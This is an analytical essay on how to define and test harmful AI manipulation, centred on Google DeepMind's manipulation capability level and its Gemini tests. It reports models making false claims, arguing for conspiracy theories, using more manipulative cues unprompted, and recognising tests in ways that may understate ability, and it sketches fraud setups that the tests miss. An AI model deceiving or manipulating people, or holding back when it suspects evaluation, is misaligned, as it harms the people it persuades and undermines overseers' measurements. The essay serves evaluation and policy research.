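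Whether making many claims counts as a manipulative tactic depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations, which the data from their 2026 experiments can't distinguish. Each claim may add a little to the case. A long list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion, while the third looks much more like bypassing someone's reason.

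There is some evidence against the third explanation, that the AI's speed stopped people from thinking. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if this explanation were right, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' did. But after several months the AI kept 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders kept 5% of theirs. On the other hand, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. Rational persuasion requires evidence that holds up when the listener examines it, and these listeners seem to have examined very little.

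The chatbots in the election study made false claims despite instructions to stick to facts. If manipulation must be deliberate, these were errors, not tactics. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition does not mention intent, so a confident falsehood that is likely to lead someone to a worse decision could count. If mistakes count, a tester will find more manipulation in chatbots that support right-leaning candidates, even though all the chatbots had the same instructions. A regulator who acted on that result would restrict one side's campaign tools more than the other's. If mistakes do not count, a model can mislead millions of people and still pass the test.

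Akbulut and colleagues write that rational persuasion "relies on transparent goals". By that standard, their Gemini model was not using rational persuasion even when it had only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. The bypass chatbot fails for the same reason, although the same speech would be acceptable if the chatbot first named the firm that paid for it.

This rule is sensible because a resident who knows that a builder is paying has a reason to ask what the chatbot left out. Disclosure may not make the chatbot much less persuasive, though. The voters who moved about 10 points in Canada and Poland knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, although that is different from knowing who is paying.

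Suppose a tester reads 100 conversations about the bypass, and a model fails if more than 20% contain a tactic. These invented figures show how the result depends on the list. Each row adds one item to those above it.

| What the tester counts as a tactic | Conversations containing a tactic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate lies and pressure | 4 | Pass |
| One-sided selection | 61 | Fail |
| Too many claims to check | 85 | Fail |
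| Confident mistakes | 92 | Fail |
| Hidden sponsor | 100 | Fail |

The chatbot wrote the same words and persuaded the same number of residents in every row. A short list of manipulative tactics misses a persuader that few people would call honest, while a long one covers so much ordinary advocacy that the mechanism-based definition loses its main advantage, which is that it doesn't count honest persuasion as manipulation.

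### When a few people hold the best persuader

A more radical objection applies even when every claim is true. Suppose the case against the bypass is as good as the case for it, but the opponents are three volunteers with a folding table, while the firm's chatbot talks to thousands of residents. The bypass wins. Nobody lied, yet the town's decision depended on who could afford the chatbot. A tester would not find this harm in any transcript, because the harm is to how the town makes decisions.

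Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways such influence could become concentrated. The first is unequal access. Large companies, campaigns and governments already spend heavily on persuasion, and AI that outperforms experts could replace the professionals they hire. The second applies even if everyone has access, because the companies that supply the models can decide which positions the models will argue for. If a model argued well for a wealth tax but refused to argue against one, the supplier would have tilted the debate even though each user heard only honest arguments. The same control has benefits. OpenAI's training presumably made GPT-5.2 refuse to promote conspiracy theories, which most people would welcome.

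The evidence is mixed on who will have access to this persuasive ability. In the 2025 experiments, post-training mattered more than model size, which favours companies with the best methods. But a small, free model also became as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the year before, so the ability may spread to many more people. That would help small charities compete with richer rivals, but it would also help extremists. Training the predictor took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, which is more than a very small group could manage.

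Persuasive AI might also leave people better informed. Political advertising is often selective or misleading, so a chatbot that gives mostly accurate facts could improve on what voters would otherwise hear. Hackenburg and colleagues also make this point, and add that the benefit depends on how accurate the model is and whether people can absorb the amount of information it gives them.

### Whether a threshold is the right remedy

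Defenders of the mechanism-based definition can accept all this and still say it concerns access, disclosure and power, not manipulation. If the firm had bought every billboard in town, nobody would call the billboards manipulative just because there were so many. Many countries limit campaign spending because of concerns about access and power. For AI, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest disclosing what developers train models to do, telling people when they are talking to an AI, and limiting political outreach.

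They can also point out that a threshold based on belief change could treat a model as dangerous for explaining the evidence for a position, which is much of what people want from a tutor or a doctor's assistant. In the 2025 experiments, models moved beliefs by 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence and by 8.3 when simply told to persuade, so only the instruction to use evidence would exceed a 10-point threshold.

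This is a strong objection to using D alone as a measure of wrongdoing, but a weaker argument against measuring D at all. Spending limits bind a registered campaign, but not a foreign government using a model on its own computers. Disclosure lets people decide how far to trust a speaker, but it may not reduce the persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Access rules also require someone to know which models need them, and measuring D can help identify those models. The developer could then check who is running political campaigns with its model while leaving the tutor alone.

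The supplier's own power is harder to address with either approach. A company's misuse threshold protects against other people misusing its model. It would not stop the company itself from choosing which side of an argument the model takes, so that check would have to come from outside the company.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The danger of honest argument depends partly on how long its effects last and how many people it reaches. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect persisted in the election study. These effects are substantial, but the researchers paid people to take part, and nobody knows how many voters would choose to discuss policy with a chatbot. If 2% of voters did so and each moved by 10 points, average opinion would move by 0.2 points. Such a shift could decide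 a very close election, but not most others.

A better test would take place during a real campaign. Researchers could randomly choose which voters to invite to talk to one side's chatbot, count those who ignore the invitation in the results, and ask everyone in the study after polling day how they voted. Some voters should also be invited to talk to the opposing side's chatbot. If the effects of two honest chatbots roughly cancelled out, the danger would lie in unequal access, which spending rules would address. If voters usually sided with whichever chatbot they talked to last, equal access would not be enough.

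It also matters how persuasive models remain when they must be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that telling the model to be truthful cut the rise in conspiracy belief by about two-thirds. But most of the conspiracy theories were false, so there were few good facts to support them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, true positions likewise had an advantage over false ones in conversation, though not when people received only bare hints. Debates over a bypass, a wealth tax or a minimum wage have true facts on both sides, so requiring accuracy may reduce an advocate's persuasiveness much less there.

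Researchers could test this with four groups of people. The first would discuss a set of policies with an ordinary AI advocate. The second would discuss the same policies with an advocate whose claims a checker verifies before they appear. The third would also talk to a checked advocate, but one that has to give the best facts on the other side as well. The fourth would chat about gardening instead. Some of the checked conversations could include extra claims that are true but irrelevant, to find out whether people respond to the sheer number of claims.

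If the effect nearly vanished once a checker removed the falsehoods, the mechanism-based definition could safely exempt what remained. If it survived the checker but shrank when the advocate had to mention the other side, much of it would come from cherry-picking, and developers would have good reason to add cherry-picking to their lists of tactics even though it is hard to judge. If irrelevant claims persuaded people as well as relevant ones, much of the effect would come from the volume of claims, and developers would have good reason to list that too. A large effect that survived all of these changes would have to come from argument that meets nearly every standard of rational persuasion. Only the belief-change definition would count such a model as dangerous, and a developer would still have to ask what people did after it convinced them.

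## Which definition Google DeepMind's harmful-manipulation level adopts

An advocate that persuades people with sound evidence alone can count as dangerous only under the belief-change definition. Whether it could reach Google DeepMind's harmful-manipulation level depends mostly on the word "manipulative", which the company does not define in the level. Google's published safety tests help clarify this by showing what it measures to decide whether a model has reached the level.

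### The level, clause by clause

Google DeepMind published the current version of its framework, 3.1, in April 2026. The framework has one critical capability level for manipulation, which a model reaches only by meeting every condition in a one-sentence definition.

| Words of the level | Condition | What the company leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "manipulative capabilities" | The model is able to manipulate, whether or not it has done so | Which abilities are manipulative |
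| "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" | The effect is large and repeatable | How large, in how many people and for how long |
| "in identified high stakes contexts" | The subject matters | Which contexts |
| "over the course of interactions with the model" | People deal with the model directly | How many interactions |
| "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm is a reasonable result, beyond what would happen without generative AI | How much harm is severe |

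The manipulative capabilities must be "sufficient to enable" the change, and the harm must result from that change. In the notation used earlier, this is T → D → H for a misused model, so the wording follows the structure of the combined definition. But T excludes nothing unless a tester can tell manipulative capabilities from other ways of changing minds.

A model's effect can be "substantial" without being "systematic", and the reverse. Suppose one model moves 10 people in 100 by 50 points and has no effect on the other 90, while another moves all 100 people by 5 points. The average change is 5 points for both. On a strict reading neither model meets the condition, because the first affects too few people to be very systematic and the second moves each person too little to be very substantial. The first model could still cause the 10 people it moves to lose their savings.

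The condition also requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour. A frightened man might pay a fraudster while still suspecting a trick, so that only his behaviour changes. The company probably didn't mean to exclude him, but its own experiments have shown that beliefs and behaviour often don't change together.

The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts. Google writes in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it concentrated on the high-risk domains its own experts judged "least remote", but doesn't name them there. Limiting the level to chosen contexts keeps it from covering a model just because it is very persuasive about trivial matters, such as whether cake is better than pie. However, the limit also excludes any new kind of fraud until someone at the company identifies it.

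Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that without generative AI there is a 2% chance each year that fraudsters pull off a scheme costing its victims £10 billion, and that a certain model would raise the chance to 3%. Then:

additional expected harm = (0.03 − 0.02) × £10 billion = £100 million a year

Nobody can measure those probabilities, and Google DeepMind does not say whether £100 million would be severe. One advantage of the wording over the EU's ban is that it seems to cover the total harm across people, so two million useless €15 subscriptions could count even though no single buyer lost much.

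The baseline is a world without generative AI, so Google DeepMind can't place a model below the level just because rival chatbots are equally persuasive. It may consider rivals later, when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a level. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it may count that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. If several companies' models became dangerously persuasive at about the same time, each company could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own.

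### An undefined adjective and an exploratory label

The glossary in version 3.1 explains terms such as "model", "alert threshold" and "safety case". Its entry for harmful manipulation is circular, because it describes the risk from models with "high manipulative capabilities". The framework does not refer to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition or to any of the philosophers' accounts.

This leaves a tester with the ordinary meaning of the word, which the philosophers disagree about. A marketing manager might even use "manipulative" to praise any skilful campaign.

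Google DeepMind labels the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, since research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent". The company's commitments still apply to the level. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google DeepMind also called its levels for misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) exploratory, and exempted them, but not the manipulation level, from its rules on when a model's risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with another category, leaving manipulation as the only level with the label.

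### From security level 2 to 2+

The sentence that defines the level is word for word the same in both versions. Most of the differences concern protection.

| | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended security for model weights | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Reason for not going higher | Harm would be slower, and society can defend itself | The same |
| Lower tier for significant but not severe harm | None | Added for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation |
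| Glossary | None | Added, without a definition of "manipulative" |

The numbers come from a scheme by RAND, a research organisation, for protecting model weights. Level 2+ adds measures such as dedicated teams to watch for insider threats, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and simulations of attacks by well-resourced adversaries. Google DeepMind raised its recommended level for cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction risks at the same time, so the change isn't evidence that the company became more worried about manipulation in particular.

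Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 or 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. It asks less for harmful manipulation because of the "lower velocity" of the harm and the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse. It thinks the extra protection from stronger security is not worth slowing down its own researchers.

The argument about speed fits politics fairly well. A propagandist has to win people over one conversation at a time, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of an AI persuader's effect on policy opinions had faded within months. The argument fits fraud less well, because a pension transferred this afternoon may be gone by the evening. There are social defences against fraud, such as banks delaying large payments, but Google DeepMind has not published evidence on how well they would work against a very persuasive model.

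OpenAI started from similar premises but reached a different conclusion. It tracks an ability closely only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and persuasion was one of the categories it dropped. Google DeepMind still tests for manipulation, but accepts weaker security because the harm is slow.

### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

One of Google's two tests on Gemini 3 Pro measured effects on people. Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and asked them to rate their view on a topic. Of these, 421 talked to a model instructed to win them over to a set position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could choose to use. The other 189 read flash cards with common arguments for or against a position. Everyone then rated their view again, and Google recorded who was willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.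 It compared the groups using odds ratios.

For the other test, Google counted tactics by scoring how often Gemini's replies contained manipulative cues. The replies came from conversations with another model that played a person making a decision, and from transcripts of the human experiment. In one condition Gemini had the same instructions to persuade as in the human experiment, and in the other it only had to help the user decide.

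| Measure | Compared with the flash cards | Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Change in beliefs and behaviour | Significantly greater on most outcomes | No significant difference |
| Frequency of manipulative cues | Does not apply | Higher, whether Gemini had to persuade or only to help |

Google concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the harmful-manipulation level. It gives no number for the threshold in its discussion of the results, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it the model scored. Its account of the cyber tests is easier to check. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, passing the alert threshold, but none of 13 more realistic ones, so Google decided that it was still below the cyber level. Google describes no similar harder test for manipulation that would separate the alert threshold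 from the level.

A single number would also be hard to choose. In the company's later nine-experiment study, odds ratios for the same model ranged from about 1 to nearly 5 depending on the subject and the outcome. Whether that model would exceed a limit of 2, for example, depends on which subject and outcome the limit applies to.

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups were small. Suppose that the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, with about 210 for each, and that around half changed their minds. The margin of error on the difference between the models would be:

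1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 210) = 0.096, or nearly 10 percentage points

One model could have changed the minds of several more people in every 100 without the difference being statistically significant. An even larger difference could have gone undetected on outcomes that apply only to part of each group, such as people who began by disagreeing.

Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. In FAR.AI's test, by contrast, Kowal and colleagues found that the same model would argue for nearly all of the plainly harmful statements they gave it. Both results can be right because the prompts and the scoring differed. Neither test measured the model's effect on people, so neither provides much evidence about whether Gemini 3 Pro reached the manipulation level.

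### Whether the tactics counted

Google says it relies "primarily" on the test of effects to judge whether a model is at or near the level, because the level "focuses specifically on misuse and manipulation". Google seems to use "manipulation" here to mean successful influence. If it defined manipulation by tactics, this focus would be a reason to rely on the count of tactics instead.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when Google had only asked it to help. Google saw no evidence that the increase made the model more effective and did not change its conclusion about the level. It said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further mitigations. Google therefore treated the higher rate as a fault in the model's behaviour, and apparently not as a step towards the threshold.

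The name of the main measure supports the same reading. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google calls the change in beliefs and behaviour "manipulative efficacy". Its researchers' term for this kind of measure, "persuasive" efficacy, is more accurate, because Google's test, like the nine experiments, has no group that hears the same case from a model forbidden to manipulate. A model that ignored the list of tactics and won people over with excellent evidence would get full credit for each person.

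### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, has a longer chapter on manipulation that covers threat models, the assessment against the level, methods for drawing out the model's full ability, and tests by outside groups. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the report's summary, in which Google describes a significant step up in capability across its frontier safety domains. Google says it cannot rule out that, without safeguards, the model approaches three thresholds, which concern cyberattacks, information about biological weapons, and the ability to act stealthily and evade human oversight.

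Manipulation is missing from that list, which suggests that Google judged Argon to be some way below the manipulation level, although the other results had risen enough to worry it. Google's chapter on safeguards against misuse is consistent with this, as it has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but none on manipulation.

Zvi reports that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise when someone is testing it, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results. A model that suspects a test might avoid guilt trips, or argue less hard for a position it thinks it should not defend, in which case both tests would underestimate the model. Zvi also doubts the trend towards holistic judgements, in which a company runs many tests and then decides how things look overall. This works in a company with a strong safety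 culture but not in one that only pretends to have one. An unpublished alert threshold raises the same problem, because outsiders have to trust the people who set it.

### Two readings of the level

On one reading, the level is a threshold for changing beliefs. A model reaches it if it can change beliefs and behaviour in important contexts enough that severe harm could reasonably result. "Manipulative" is then little more than a label for that ability.

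On the other reading, "manipulative" has the meaning El-Sayed and colleagues give it, so the change has to come from exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The level then requires these tactics as well as an effect and a harm, which is the combined definition.

The two readings agree about most models. Suppose each of these invented models argues for a worthless investment, and many people could lose their savings.

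| What the model does | Belief-change reading | Reading with El-Sayed and colleagues' definition | Google's test of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about the returns, and many people invest | Reaches the level | Reaches the level | High score |
| Tries guilt in half its replies, and nobody invests | Does not reach it | Does not reach it | Low score |
| Gives accurate arguments with no manipulative tactic, and many people invest | Reaches the level | Does not reach it | High score |

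Only the accurate persuader divides them, and Google's test would treat it exactly like the liar.

The best evidence that the level includes El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is its use of the word "manipulative". Google DeepMind could have written "persuasive capabilities" instead, and its researchers had carefully distinguished persuasion from manipulation in a paper more than a year earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) also used "manipulative" when it announced the level. Google says it based its threat modelling on El-Sayed and colleagues' work, and it gave the model manipulative tactics to use in the tests.

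For the threat modelling, Google mainly took the division between process harm and outcome harm from El-Sayed and colleagues. It writes that its framework "focuses on outcome harms" because the framework is about capabilities. The tactics in the experiment were optional and were meant to make the model as effective as a misuser could make it. A tester would estimate D(u), the change in belief under the worst instructions, in this way under any definition of manipulation. In its March 2026 summary of the research, Google DeepMind (2026) described the level as covering capabilities that someone could misuse "to systematically change beliefs and behaviors", and used the word "manipulative" only in the level's name.

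The way the framework defines its levels is another reason not to put much weight on the word "manipulative." Google DeepMind defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to cause severe harm. If a model could cause severe harm by honest argument, manipulative tactics would not belong in that set. This reason holds only if honest argument can cause severe harm, which the experiments on political persuasion have left open.

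The level's wording leans only weakly towards the combined definition, because its one reference to technique is a word that Google never defines. Google's tests support the belief-change definition much more strongly. In the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, Google relied mainly on how far beliefs and behaviour moved, and did not let a rise in manipulative tactics affect the result. For that model, Google therefore applied the level as a belief-change threshold limited by context and severe harm.

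This is not certain. The word "primarily" leaves some room for the count of tactics, which Google might weigh more heavily for a model closer to the threshold. Crossing an alert threshold also only triggers closer analysis, in which the company's experts could decide that a model had persuaded people honestly and was therefore below the harmful-manipulation level. No published case shows what they would do.

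### How much the harm condition decides

If the level had no harm condition, Google might have to say that chatbots have already reached it. In experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the AI persuaders that beat champion debaters included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the results do not show that anyone came to severe harm.

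Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects in these studies have not carried over to the real world. If they had, the consequences should be visible, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use a persuader that beats human experts, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. This supports Google's decision to require expected harm as well as a change of belief. The lack of evidence is less reassuring about fraud and covert propaganda, because the people behind them try to stay hidden. Campaigns may also have been slow to adopt the tools.

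Google measures the change in belief but has to judge the harm. It says that since version 3 it has tried to assess more directly the extra harm a model might do in the real world, and to rely less on capability alone. It does not describe how it gets from an odds ratio to an estimate of harm.

The change of approach has already affected other thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the old alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions, but did not cross the new threshold, which Google calls better calibrated to real-world harm. The new threshold may well be more accurate, but models of similar ability can get very different verdicts when Google revises its estimate of harm. Estimates of harm from manipulation are especially uncertain, so Google's judgement there could matter more than anything it measures.

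### A model that debunks well

A chatbot that is excellent at talking people out of conspiracy theories would not reach Google DeepMind's harmful-manipulation level through debunking alone. It changes beliefs substantially in conversation, and a rumour about vaccines could easily count as a high-stakes context, but persuading parents that a vaccine is safe doesn't produce additional severe harm. In this respect, the harm condition gives a better result than a threshold based on belief change alone.

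The level concerns misuse, though, so a tester also has to ask how much the same chatbot could help someone who wanted parents to refuse the vaccine. Gemini 3 Pro lowered belief in conspiracy theories in one set of experiments, but raised it when Costello and colleagues told it to argue for them. Participants who talked to a model arguing for a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than those who talked to one arguing against, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. A company therefore couldn't rely on users' complaints to reveal the problem.

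If the level is read using El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, a tester who saw only accurate debunking might clear the model without ever asking it to argue the other side. Google's test is less prone to this mistake because it measures how much beliefs change, regardless of the arguments the model uses.

A harder case is a model like GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. Google DeepMind says its capability assessments consider what a model might do without appropriate safeguards. A trained refusal is a safeguard, so the company should ignore it when deciding whether a model has reached the level, and take it into account when deciding whether to release the model. That means testing a version that does not refuse. Google's account of the manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro describes the instructions the model received and does not mention removing its safety training.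 If the model held back in some conversations, its score would understate what someone who stole its weights could do with it.

### What falls outside the tests

The phrase "interactions with the model" excludes a common way of using AI to influence people, in which the target never interacts with the model. A propagandist can have a model write thousands of articles and social media posts, and a fraudster can paste a victim's emails into a chatbot and send back its replies as his own. Google DeepMind confirms this narrower scope by describing the level as concerning "direct human-AI interactions".

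Leaving out written content makes the tests simpler, but conversation may not be essential. In the debunking experiments, one tailored message had most of the effect of a full exchange. The company says other safety practices cover risks outside the framework, and these may include influence campaigns. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice could not rely on this level alone, because the Code also covers tailored messages.

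The tests also have gaps. In the Gemini 3 Pro experiment, each participant talked alone with one chatbot. A fraudster could set up an investment group chat in which nine of the ten members are copies of a model posing as investors pleased with their returns. Most of the pressure would come from the others' apparent agreement, so no message would need to contain a threat or a guilt trip. The level could apply because the victim is interacting with the model, but an experiment with one chatbot per person would not measure the effect of the group.

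The tests also used written conversation and flash cards, whereas fraudsters can use voice and video. A transcript doesn't record tone of voice, facial expression or gaze. A caller who sounds like a frightened daughter may need much less argument to persuade someone than a chatbot does.

Duration is another gap. The level refers to "interactions" in the plural, which fits a model that works on someone for months, but participants had only one conversation with the model. Someone who falls for a person online over a winter and is then asked for money has had a very different experience from someone who argued about public policy for a few minutes. A company would find it difficult to reproduce the first experience with volunteers, even if an ethics board allowed it, but it could begin with several harmless conversations over a few weeks to find out whether the effect grows, levels off or wears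 out.
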